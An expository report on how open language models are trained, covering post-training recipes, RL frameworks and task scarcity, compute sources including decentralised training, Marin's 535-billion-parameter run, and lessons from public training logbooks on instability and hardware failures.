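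Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning understated the starting model's score, which made the gain from training look larger. Adding a few worked examples to the starting model's prompt requires no further training, and they write that a trained model should at least beat the score this produces.

Many later studies have the same weakness. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Leakage is easier to investigate in a fully open model. Ai2 designed part of its November 2025 Olmo 3 release for this purpose, providing a pretrained model and a set of problems for studying reinforcement learning from scratch. Ai2 also repeated the random-reward experiment and found no improvement, which suggests that leaked answers were not inflating its results.

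### Snowball

Ai2 trained Olmo 3's reasoning models in the same order as Tülu 3, first on example answers, then on preference pairs, and finally with RLVR. By 2026 some leading recipes had become more complicated. Lambert describes how Xiaomi, for MiMo-V2-Flash, and then DeepSeek, for V4, used specialist models for different kinds of task as teachers for a single final model.

Marin's first serious attempt at post-training produced Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model released on 29 October 2026. It has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that the team made more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and reasoning behind each. The released version descends from a network of 14 models linked by 15 steps.

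Some of those steps fine-tuned a model on examples and others applied RLVR. The rest used final-token preference optimisation, which corrects the model's choice of a single token at the end of a passage, or merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. Most versions got worse on at least some tests, so the team compared them across a whole set of benchmarks and kept a series of versions, each built on the last, that improved overall. By that measure, Feuer places Snowball level with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

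Researchers outside the organisations that run Marin made substantial contributions for the first time. One at Berkeley produced a version that was better at using the command line, and another there trained a model specialised for coding and worked on the reinforcement-learning software. A third, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, trained Snowball to correct its own mistakes.

### Are the frameworks immature?

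Marin built its post-training software from two public projects, SkyRL and Harbor. But Feuer considers open reinforcement-learning frameworks immature compared with those at the leading laboratories, and writes that start-ups have responded by hiring large engineering teams to build private frameworks, sometimes releasing a weaker version. Meta's pause on torchforge is consistent with this view, as is Baseten's report that simple runs on TorchTitan failed in ways that were hard to trace. Baseten is developing its own packages on top of Megatron, which its engineer finds more reliable. Baseten also sells training services, so it has some interest in presenting the free software as difficult.

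The Chinese laboratories' work is strong evidence against Feuer's complaint. ByteDance maintains verl and used it for DAPO, and Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 with slime. Public code can therefore support large runs with good results. But these companies employ the people who wrote the software, and outsiders can't tell how much they add to it internally. The complaint is more convincing about what it takes a newcomer to get a framework working than about what the frameworks can do.

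### Are good tasks scarce?

Feuer also complains that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public. Hall explains why in an essay for Open Athena, the non-profit behind Marin. Pretraining uses documents, which people have been writing and saving for centuries, while reinforcement learning uses tasks. A reusable task needs a starting state that can be restored exactly, a clear goal, tools, and a way to grade the result. People rarely record all of these when they work.

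Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions of their code, write down what needs fixing and keep tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, started from a little over 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and changed a test. About 80 percent of those would not run properly when rebuilt, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and the programmers flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI published 500 as "Verified", and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

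The Chinese laboratories' releases largely support Feuer here. DAPO came with its dataset, but the dataset consists of mathematics problems, which are among the easiest tasks to check. For their strongest agents, Chinese companies have generally published weights and a technical report but withheld most of the training tasks. Lambert also lists open environments among the topics that published research has badly neglected.

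Ai2 has shown that a small model can be trained well on tasks made by software. On 1 December 2026 it released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching through documents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a program that turns a collection of documents and some seed facts into questions, grading criteria and a private search engine. A training run can involve about 10 million searches. In Ai2's comparison, search fees were $17.52 with the private engine and $4,548 on the live web, and the average wait for results per attempt was 0.8 seconds instead of 186. The agent beat Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks, and it worked equally well on the live web. Ai2 released the environments and the program that builds them.

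Searching suits this approach because the documents already exist and a question can be based on a known passage. Office work is harder to grade. The start-up Paper Instruments considered using records of real requests but found that users leave too much unsaid (*Ultramarine 1 Flash*, 2026). Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue or by market value, and a grader that assumes one reading would penalise answers based on the other. Tasks written by experts avoid this ambiguity but cost too much to produce in large numbers.

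The company instead generated all its tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, each with a list of specific criteria for a language model to check. It used them to train Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks. Such graders remain a weak point. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge marked more criteria as met as training went on, and the share of these new marks that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent. A stronger judge showed no such trend but would cost more to run.

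Ready-made tasks are scarce, as Feuer and Hall argue, but a capable team can now make its own in some fields. Generating attempts at those tasks takes a lot of compute. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026. He warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large budgets, much as pretraining did at the start of 2023.

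## How do open projects get enough compute?

A team that downloads a framework, a dataset and a recipe still has to find GPUs. The 58,000 GPU-hours in the 7-billion-parameter example would cost about $174,000, excluding trial runs, at $3 an hour for an H100, the same rate as for Karpathy's $100 chatbot. Start-ups can pay for this with investors' money. Universities and non-profits mostly depend on donated chips or public research clusters. A few groups have linked participants' machines over the internet.

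### Donated chips, credits and public clusters

Cloud companies were early donors. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, supplied the machines EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. Google lets academics apply for free use of its TPUs through the TPU Research Cloud. Other companies give researchers credits for renting machines. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits to the NAIRR pilot, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started in January 2024 to give researchers access to AI computing. That sum would pay for about 115 runs like the example, but the pilot has supported hundreds of projects, so an average project's share would not cover one run.

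Some universities have clusters large enough for serious pretraining if one team can have much of the machine to itself. *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) reports that Stanford devoted 192 H100s on its Marlowe cluster to training a single 32-billion-parameter model. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, more than twice what the example needs. National supercomputers offer the same kind of access on a larger scale.

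Other public GPUs are too scattered to train large models. FABRIC, an NSF-funded network that academics can use for free, has 173 GPUs spread over 39 sites in North America and Europe. In *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, Rao (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 on groups of four GPUs, some in one place and some as far apart as Georgia and Amsterdam, where a signal's round trip took 103 milliseconds. Between distant sites, the fastest method combined pipeline parallelism with splitting individual layers within each site. When a model fitted on the GPUs of one machine, simpler methods such as data parallelism were faster. FABRIC is useful for small models on specialised data, but the GPUs tested have at most 24 GB of memory and are shared with other researchers.

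The largest American grant for open models goes to Ai2. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for a five-year project it leads to build fully open models for scientists. The NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million.

### How Marin got its GPUs

Marin has used several of these sources. David Hall and Percy Liang started it in 2024 with 512 TPU cores from Google's programme. Hall recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that their first model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. They began training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, on TPUs that Google could take back at any time. Marin's one full-time employee could not keep up with the interruptions and a troubled training run, and the project eventually moved to dedicated chips. The finished model still outperformed OLMo 2 32B, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training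 Marin 32B* (2025).

Open Athena, which aims to give academics access to frontier AI, then took Marin in and expanded its full-time staff to ten. The charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori provided the GPUs for Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces the gift but gives no dollar value. CoreWeave made 768 Nvidia GB200s available from 15 July 2026, several weeks early.

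Marin's software had run its large models on TPUs, so the team had to adapt it to Nvidia hardware. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that the team found no existing implementation of expert parallelism that ran well enough with JAX on GPUs, so it wrote its own.

### A model designed around a deadline

The team wanted the best model it could produce by December. Dial, who led the design, allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays. Every week the team asked whether to launch or spend another week making the code faster. A week is almost 9 percent of an 80-day run, so another week's work had to speed up training by about 10 percent to make up for the lost time. The team could also improve the code after launch, which was another reason not to wait.

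The deadline was also a reason to choose a familiar design. Marin had already trained two mixture-of-experts models, including Snowball, with about 10²³ FLOP each, and neither had a loss spike. A very different network would have lacked this evidence of stability, so it would have had to be much better to be worth choosing. Dial argues that slightly lower quality would only slightly reduce the value of a model meant to approach the frontier, whereas a failed run would leave Marin with nothing to build on.

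The biggest change was the model's size, which grew from a planned 360 billion parameters to 535 billion. The planned model, with 23 billion active parameters, was the largest the team could train with sharding alone on one rack of GPUs. About 97 percent of its parameters were in the experts, and under sharding each GPU has to fetch a layer's experts before using them. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains how expert parallelism, which moves the tokens instead of the experts, made room for the larger model without increasing the number of active parameters.

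The sizes involved show why this helps. In the larger model, one layer's experts take up about 21 GB in 16-bit numbers. Each GPU handles 65,536 tokens at a time and sends each to eight of the layer's 384 experts. The team compressed each token from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it, so the outgoing data comes to

65,536 tokens × 8 experts × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 3.2 GB.

Sending the results back adds another 3.2 GB, so in total the GPU moves less than a third as much data as it would by fetching the experts. The traffic can also stay inside a rack, where each GPU can send 900 GB a second, compared with 50 GB a second between racks. The model's parameters, gradients and optimizer values need about 8.6 terabytes of memory, and the 64 GPUs that CoreWeave guaranteed in each rack have about 12.7 terabytes.

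The drawback of this method is that each expert has a fixed capacity, so when too many tokens choose the same one, the software drops the excess. Wojdyla reports that the run dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments. Two shared experts in each layer process every token, so a dropped token still gets some expert processing. Longer texts increase the share dropped because each batch then contains fewer separate texts and its tokens are less varied. In an earlier Marin test, the share rose from about 7 to 40 percent as texts grew from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. The team therefore started the main run with 4,000-token texts and lengthened them later.

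### Faults and a forecast

Before launch, Dial worried most about a fault that nobody had thought to look for. The team ran its code on the new GPUs as much as possible and studied the graphs by eye. In about one test run in ten, the size of the output layer's parameters collapsed at roughly one step in 10,000. An error in a calculation divided among GPUs caused the collapses. At that rate, the main run of about 390,000 steps would have hit the fault about 39 times if it had been affected.

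Another fault became clear only above the planned learning rate. The method behind MuonH holds each weight matrix at a fixed size, and the team had extended it to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the planned rate, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. Raising the rate by a fifth increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by two fifths increased it to about 700 times. The team stopped applying the method to the embedding. It also kept a penalty on very large output scores, because it had found that the loss blew up without one in models trained on very many tokens.

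Some of this evidence came from a "scaling ladder", a series of four smaller models with the same recipe, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters. Huxiu reports that the ladder took about 1 percent of the main run's compute. The team fitted a curve to compute and loss and extended it to the full model, so that they could catch a fault early if the loss rose well above the curve during training. The ladder also gave the team an idea of which irregularities were normal. In some of the small models, gradients grew for the first 40 percent of training and then shrank as the learning rate fell, so the same pattern in the large model would not be a reason to stop.

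Early in the run, Marin published a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many kinds of source. Earlier results gave some reason to trust the forecast. The two previous mixture-of-experts runs had finished within 1 percent of their predicted loss, and Hall writes that a method for dense models had predicted runs 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent. On 3 September, about two weeks into the new run, he reported that it was "going almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. The system recovered automatically from hardware failures, and the team had not needed to set up a pager for on-call staff.

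The final score is a weaker test of the forecast than those early weeks. Open Athena described the forecast as a lower bound because the team intended to keep improving the run, and it did change the data mixture and how the GPUs exchanged tokens. These changes could therefore produce a better score than predicted even if the curve was slightly wrong.

### How fast the run went

Pretraining began in mid-August and finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the planned date of 1 December. The rule from the first section gives its compute as

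6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Over about 80 days, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The run seems to have used 704 of the 768 GPUs. Huxiu reports 11 racks. At 64 GPUs and 1,024 texts per rack, they would process 46.1 million tokens a step, which matches Dial's figure exactly. Each GPU therefore performed about 510 trillion operations a second, or 20 percent of the roughly 2,500 trillion that Nvidia advertises for 16-bit arithmetic. Wojdyla's figure is 21.5 percent. Pauses in the run and the attention calculations that the rule leaves out could easily explain the difference.

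Ai2 reached 43 percent utilisation on H100s with its dense 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, about twice Marin's figure. But a GB200 is so much faster than an H100 that each of Marin's chips still did more useful work per second. Better software could have shortened Marin's run considerably, if the team had had time to write it.

Marin's pretraining run took about 1.35 million GPU-hours. At the $4.00 an hour that Luo and colleagues found for an H200, a less powerful chip, it would cost $5.4 million. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, gives GB200 prices of about $0.5 million for half of GPT-3's training compute and about $4 million for ten times that amount. At those rates, Marin's run would cost $6 million to $8 million. Neither estimate includes salaries, the experiments before launch or post-training.

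### Training over slow connections

A group without a donor could try to combine its members' GPUs, but communication between them would be too slow under ordinary data parallelism, in which GPUs exchange gradients at every step. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the 16-bit gradients take up 20 GB, and sending them once over a one-gigabit internet connection takes 160 seconds. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, communication alone would take years.

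DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges rare:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy separately for many steps, typically hundreds, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, or "pseudo-gradient", summarises everything its copy has learned in that period.
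4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model.
5. All sites load the updated model and begin again.

When sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they communicate 500 times less often. In DeepMind's test, training eight copies of a model this way worked as well as ordinary training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which limits how long the interval can be.

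Prime Intellect used the method in 2024 for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied GPUs on three continents, with up to 14 eight-GPU servers working at once. The servers exchanged updates every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic by a factor of about 400. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the interval between exchanges at 38 minutes. The GPUs spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing, so slow connections took up at most about a sixth of it. The run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter example.

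Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200s. They used SparseLoCo, a method related to DiLoCo that heavily compresses the updates. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth as much as Marin's run.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant's run without approval, so the organisers needed protection against useless or harmful updates. Software called Gauntlet scored each participant's update and selected which ones to include in the shared model. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, so the people supplying GPUs had a financial incentive to take part.

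These projects could not have used ordinary home computers either. DiLoCo reduces communication between sites, but each site still needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1,152 GB, which fits on eight B200s but is far more than a gaming PC has. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, Marin's pretraining would take 29 days. But Folding@home divides its work into small jobs that run independently, and Kryś and colleagues warn that its speed does not translate directly to AI training.

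It is also unclear how much these methods reduce model quality. Kryś and colleagues found that the early decentralised models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though their developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. Import AI compares Covenant-72B to the models people were happy to use in 2023 or 2024. The comparison is weak evidence about SparseLoCo's effect on quality, because Covenant-72B was also trained with far less compute than current models.

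Reinforcement learning should suit slow connections better, since most of the machines only generate answers and can receive new weights occasionally and send back text. Prime Intellect tried this with the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 in 2025, but in later tests the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from. Kryś and colleagues note that the fault may lie in reinforcement learning methods generally. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released that November, on 512 H200s in a single cluster.

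Large companies can use low-communication methods too and have more GPUs to connect. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Decentralised training may make oversight harder for governments, but Kryś and colleagues do not expect it to reduce the advantage of having more compute.

### The gap in compute

| Run | Source of the compute | FLOP | Relative to Marin |
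|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 contributors | 6 × 10²² | 0.02 |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.2 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Huang Foundation | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Beam | Reflection, a company | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, a company | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, a frontier laboratory | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 200 |

With one gift, Marin came close to the pretraining compute of Beam, an open-weight model from a well-funded start-up. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model of the same name with 41 billion active parameters, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was several times that of Marin or Beam. The leading laboratories do not publish their figures, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, including a large amount of reinforcement learning,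 at a cost of about $490 million. The largest runs since Grok 4's release in July 2025 have probably used more.

A second gift of the same size would therefore do little to close the gap. Even the $152 million for Ai2's project, spread over five years, is less than a third of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 alone.

The gap in results may be even larger if private recipes use compute more efficiently. Magic estimates that training a model as good as its own with the recipe for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, would cost more than $100 million. But Magic wrote the tests used in this comparison. It also designed its recipe mainly for coding and AI research, so the advantage would probably be smaller for a general-purpose model.

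## What know-how do published recipes leave out?

Two teams can use the same GPUs, data and recipe and still get different results, because one may be better at noticing when a run is going wrong and working out why. Skill like this, which people cannot fully pass on in writing, is called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, introduced the idea, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face without being able to explain how.

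In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with someone who had built one. Even the builders sometimes did not know which details mattered. For example, one wire had to be short, and people who copied a working laser could get this right without realising it.

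Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. The American designers they interviewed relied on judgement gained over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing these weapons for long enough, much of the ability to make them could disappear even if the documents survived.

Large training runs may depend on the same kind of skill. If so, free software and recipes will mainly help people who already know how to train models or can ask someone who does. A few developers have published frank records of what went wrong in their runs, so outsiders can check whether this skill mattered.

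### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model designed to match GPT-3, on 992 A100s between November 2021 and January 2022. It also released its on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two main kinds of trouble.

Broken hardware was one problem. At least 35 times, Meta's engineers had to stop the run, test the machines, remove the suspect ones and resume from the last checkpoint. The software probably restarted the run automatically another 70 times or more. Over two months, Meta took more than 100 machines out of service.

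The other was divergence, in which the loss rises and does not come back down. Engineers could rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but they had to choose the right checkpoint. The run used a 16-bit number format called FP16, which rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor and reduces the factor whenever a number gets too large. Before a divergence, the factor tended to fall towards zero while the outputs of the last layer grew. The team therefore restarted only from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and the outputs went on to shrink. They also tried a simpler optimizer, which soon stopped making progress, and resetting the scaling factor, which rescued the run from some divergences but not all. A newer version of Megatron-LM helped limit the outputs and made training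 faster.

Meta published the resulting learning-rate schedule, but copying it would be of little use because the team improvised many of the changes in response to this model's instability. Another team could only learn from it which warning signs to look for.

*OPT-175B*, a page of engineering notes on Meta's training run, estimates that the GPUs were training only 52 to 59 percent of the time. At the speed Zhang and colleagues reported, the computation would have taken about 33 days, but the run took 56 to 63. They give that speed as a maximum, so the run probably lost less time than the estimate implies.

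### BLOOM

BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face launched to make an open version of GPT-3, lost even more time because of FP16. It spent several months training a 104-billion-parameter model, but the loss kept diverging and it eventually gave up on the model. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that the largest values in the calculation had overflowed. FP16 cannot represent a number above 65,504, so even 256 × 256 is too large.

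The fix was to switch to BF16, another 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of numbers with less precision. Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer at Microsoft, wrote an optimizer for it that adds up the gradients in 32-bit numbers to limit rounding errors. BigScience then trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) puts the training time at about three and a half months, or 1.08 million compute hours. Hugging Face describes the run as relatively smooth, but Foreman's lecture from Argonne lists "frequent loss spikes" for it.

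BigScience had the kind of personal help that Collins's laser builders needed. DeepSpeed's developers spent many weeks on the project, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM team answered many questions. Both teams had trained a 530-billion-parameter model and advised against FP16, but by then BigScience had learned this from its own failure.

### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's staff had already trained several families of models when they trained SmolLM3 in 2025. Even so, the company's playbook describes four faults that appeared only in the full run, on 384 GPUs.

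| Symptom | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed collapsed within hours of launch | Shared storage was nearly full and kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset | Copy the dataset to every server and keep a spare server loaded with it |
| Speed still dropped sharply at intervals | The data loader built an index that grew with the number of training steps | Use the loader from SmolLM2 |
| The loss became noisier | The replacement loader read each document in order, so one long, poor code file could fill a batch | Shuffle the data again, which took about an hour |
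| The model did worse than a smaller predecessor | GPUs that shared a layer started from the same random numbers | Change the random seeds and start again |

The team first blamed the second fault on hardware, but the same drops appeared on every server they tested alone and became smaller when they configured a shorter run. Their earlier tests had all been short. They recognised the third fault because someone remembered a similar one from years before.

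The fourth fault was the most expensive. The loss fell smoothly for two days, but after about 1 trillion tokens the 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same point. The main untested difference was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had been small enough to do without. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the version with it was consistently worse. Both GPUs in each pair had used the same random seed, so the two halves of a layer started with related values instead of independent ones.

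Changing one line of code fixed this, but the model was already damaged, so Hugging Face restarted from the beginning. It lost two days on 384 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. The fault was in Nanotron, the company's public framework, so anyone who had used tensor parallelism with the same version could have had it too. They might never have known, because the model still trained and its scores still rose. Hugging Face noticed only because it could compare the model with SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints, and it found the cause within a day because it had already tested almost everything else that had changed.

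Post-training had a similar fault. A bug deleted the system message, which tells a model how to behave, from every training example. The benchmarks didn't reveal the bug. The staff found it when the model ignored their request to talk like a pirate.

Published advice can also fail on a new model. One paper recommended that code make up 25 percent of the training data. When Hugging Face tried this, its model's scores on English tests fell significantly, and it settled on 10 percent. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

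### Marin 32B

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows that a team can know about a remedy and still not use it in time. The loss spiked much more often than it had with Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, though it recovered quickly each time. Marin was posting its results publicly and asked outsiders what they thought. According to Marin, some said the run was doomed, while others it trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

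The team tried to limit the damage by capping the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and by skipping unusually large updates, on a tip from Ai2's Luca Soldaini. These measures reduced some spikes but did not stop them. Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its previous level. Rebuilding the optimizer's averages helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimizer looked promising until the loss began to rise.

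The team finally added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares so that their match scores cannot become extremely large. The engineers kept the existing weights and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes stopped. Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps with this problem. Marin's engineers knew this but had left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it.

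A more expensive problem appeared in the final stage, when the learning rate falls and the data improves. The finished model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because its training data included the test questions. The team had changed its code to remove them, but an old copy of a dataset on Marin's cluster still contained them. The leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, so training on them lowered the model's score instead of raising it.

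The training loss also changed suddenly near step 190,000, while the loss on separate test text did not. This suggested a change in the data rather than a fault in the model. To shuffle *N* items without storing a huge list, Marin's software had put item

(*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *N*

in position *x*. With ten items, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. If *a* is very small compared with *N*, neighbouring items stay close together, and a batch can contain a lot of similar text. Marin switched to a method that mixes the positions more thoroughly, replaced the contaminated mathematics data and repeated the whole stage. Marin lists this stage at 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished model's total. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 and a programming score from 29.3 to 42.7, though the team had also added new code data.

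Accounts differ on how hard the run was for Marin's one full-time engineer. The Google Open Source Blog, which was promoting Google's chips, says one researcher kept the run going all summer "while mostly working on other Marin projects". Hall writes that one person was not enough. Both can be true, because the software recovered almost automatically when Google took chips back, but a person had to decide what to do about the spikes.

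### How often hardware fails

GPU failures are common, and a large run usually has to stop if one GPU fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports an average of one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM. The last column below shows the reported failures per GPU per week.

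| Run | GPUs | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week | 3–5 |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | Almost every week | About 2 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 restarts in two months | About 12 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | 419 in 54 days | 3.4 |

The projects counted failures differently, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable. OPT-175B had a high failure rate per GPU, but Llama 3's was close to BLOOM's, even though Llama 3 used about 40 times as many GPUs. Large runs fail more often mainly because they have more parts. At Llama 3's rate, the 7-billion-parameter example, which takes 256 GPUs about nine and a half days, would have roughly one failure, which someone could handle by hand. Llama 3 failed about every three hours for 54 days, which is too often to restart by hand.

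Teams usually keep spare machines to replace ones that break. The BLOOM and K2 training runs each had four spare eight-GPU servers.

### Errors that give no warning

Some faulty chips keep working but return wrong numbers. The developers of Falcon, a model family from the United Arab Emirates, traced most of their hardware failures to damaged memory in A100 GPUs. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that these faults did not always produce an error code but usually turned results into "NaN", the marker for an undefined number. Because the cloud provider assigned a new, anonymous set of machines at every restart, the team could not keep a list of bad ones. Instead, it ran large matrix multiplications on every GPU before each start and watched for NaNs during training.

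Wrong but plausible numbers are harder to catch, because the loss can stay close to normal while the parameters slowly drift from the values healthy chips would have produced.

The number format can cause failures even on healthy chips. When Argonne tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model, runs with three different optimizers failed within 14 steps. The gradients became infinite one step before the loss did, and until then the loss looked flat. Foreman attributes this to the limits of BF16 in such a wide network, though the same format kept BLOOM's training from failing. A short test had suggested a safe range of learning rates for each optimizer, but the one whose range looked safest failed first. Foreman recommends a longer warm-up and a cap on the gradients. In August 2026 he still listed the 80-billion-parameter run as failed.

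Loss spikes sometimes have a simple fix. Falcon's developers returned to the last checkpoint before each spike and skipped the next billion tokens. Marin's developers also tried skipping the step that caused their worst spike, but this did not help because the network's design caused the instability. Engineers have to distinguish the two cases using curves that look similar, and they do not fully understand what causes spikes.

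### When 50,000 processes start at once

A supercomputer's shared storage can fail before training begins. Loading PyTorch makes Python look up or open thousands of small files, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. But Argonne's Aurora supercomputer may start 50,000 Python processes together, and they all send these requests to the server that keeps track of where files are. That server cannot answer so many requests, even though the disks can deliver the data quickly enough.

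Copying the software to each machine first avoids the problem, but copying it file by file took one to two hours on more than 256 machines. Foreman's team instead reads one compressed copy from shared storage. Each machine that receives the copy passes it to up to eight others, so the number of sources grows as it spreads. This takes 70 seconds for 8 machines and about 12.5 minutes for 4,096.

Writing checkpoints caused similar trouble. Saving them in the background shortened the pauses in training, but in the first version too many processes wrote at once. Their traffic competed with the training traffic on the same network and crashed the whole job. The team fixed this by limiting how many processes could write at a time.

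Someone who had only trained on one server would have no reason to expect either fault. But once Argonne had found them, it could put the fixes into a program that anyone can download.

### How skill becomes text and code

Much of the once-tacit knowledge in these records is now built into software and published model designs. BigScience lost months to FP16, but a new team can avoid the problem by choosing BF16 in a configuration file. Qwen3's published design includes QK-Norm. Hugging Face corrected the random seeds in Nanotron, so later users do not have to find the fault themselves.

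The records are also easy to find. BigScience's code repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, includes diaries of the project's main runs and a summary of lessons learned. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) collects public training logbooks and calls them one of the best sources for learning how to deal with instability. Fully open models now come with intermediate checkpoints, so a newcomer can make the kind of comparison that exposed SmolLM3's fault.

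A good training recipe can save a great deal of compute and time because it lets others use the results of earlier experiments without repeating them, even though most of those experiments never appear in a paper. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that the experiments behind a model can take about ten times the resources of the final run.

Automatic recovery now handles much of the routine work. Argonne reserves 522 machines for a run that needs 512, which leaves ten spares. When the job stops, a program checks whether it finished, ran out of time or hit a bad machine, and replaces any bad machine with a spare. If the job fails twice before completing a single step, the program stops restarting it, because the configuration is probably wrong and another restart would repeat the error. Marin's 535-billion run recovered from hardware failures in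 a similar way.

Software can look for silent faults too. In seven weeks, Argonne's team imported 46 updates from TorchTitan, any of which could have subtly changed the training. After each update, a program runs 50 training steps and checks that the loss, gradients and memory use match the earlier results exactly. ByteDance goes further with a tool that looks for the first mismatch between calculations that should agree. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty faults in real training jobs, cutting debugging time from days to minutes.

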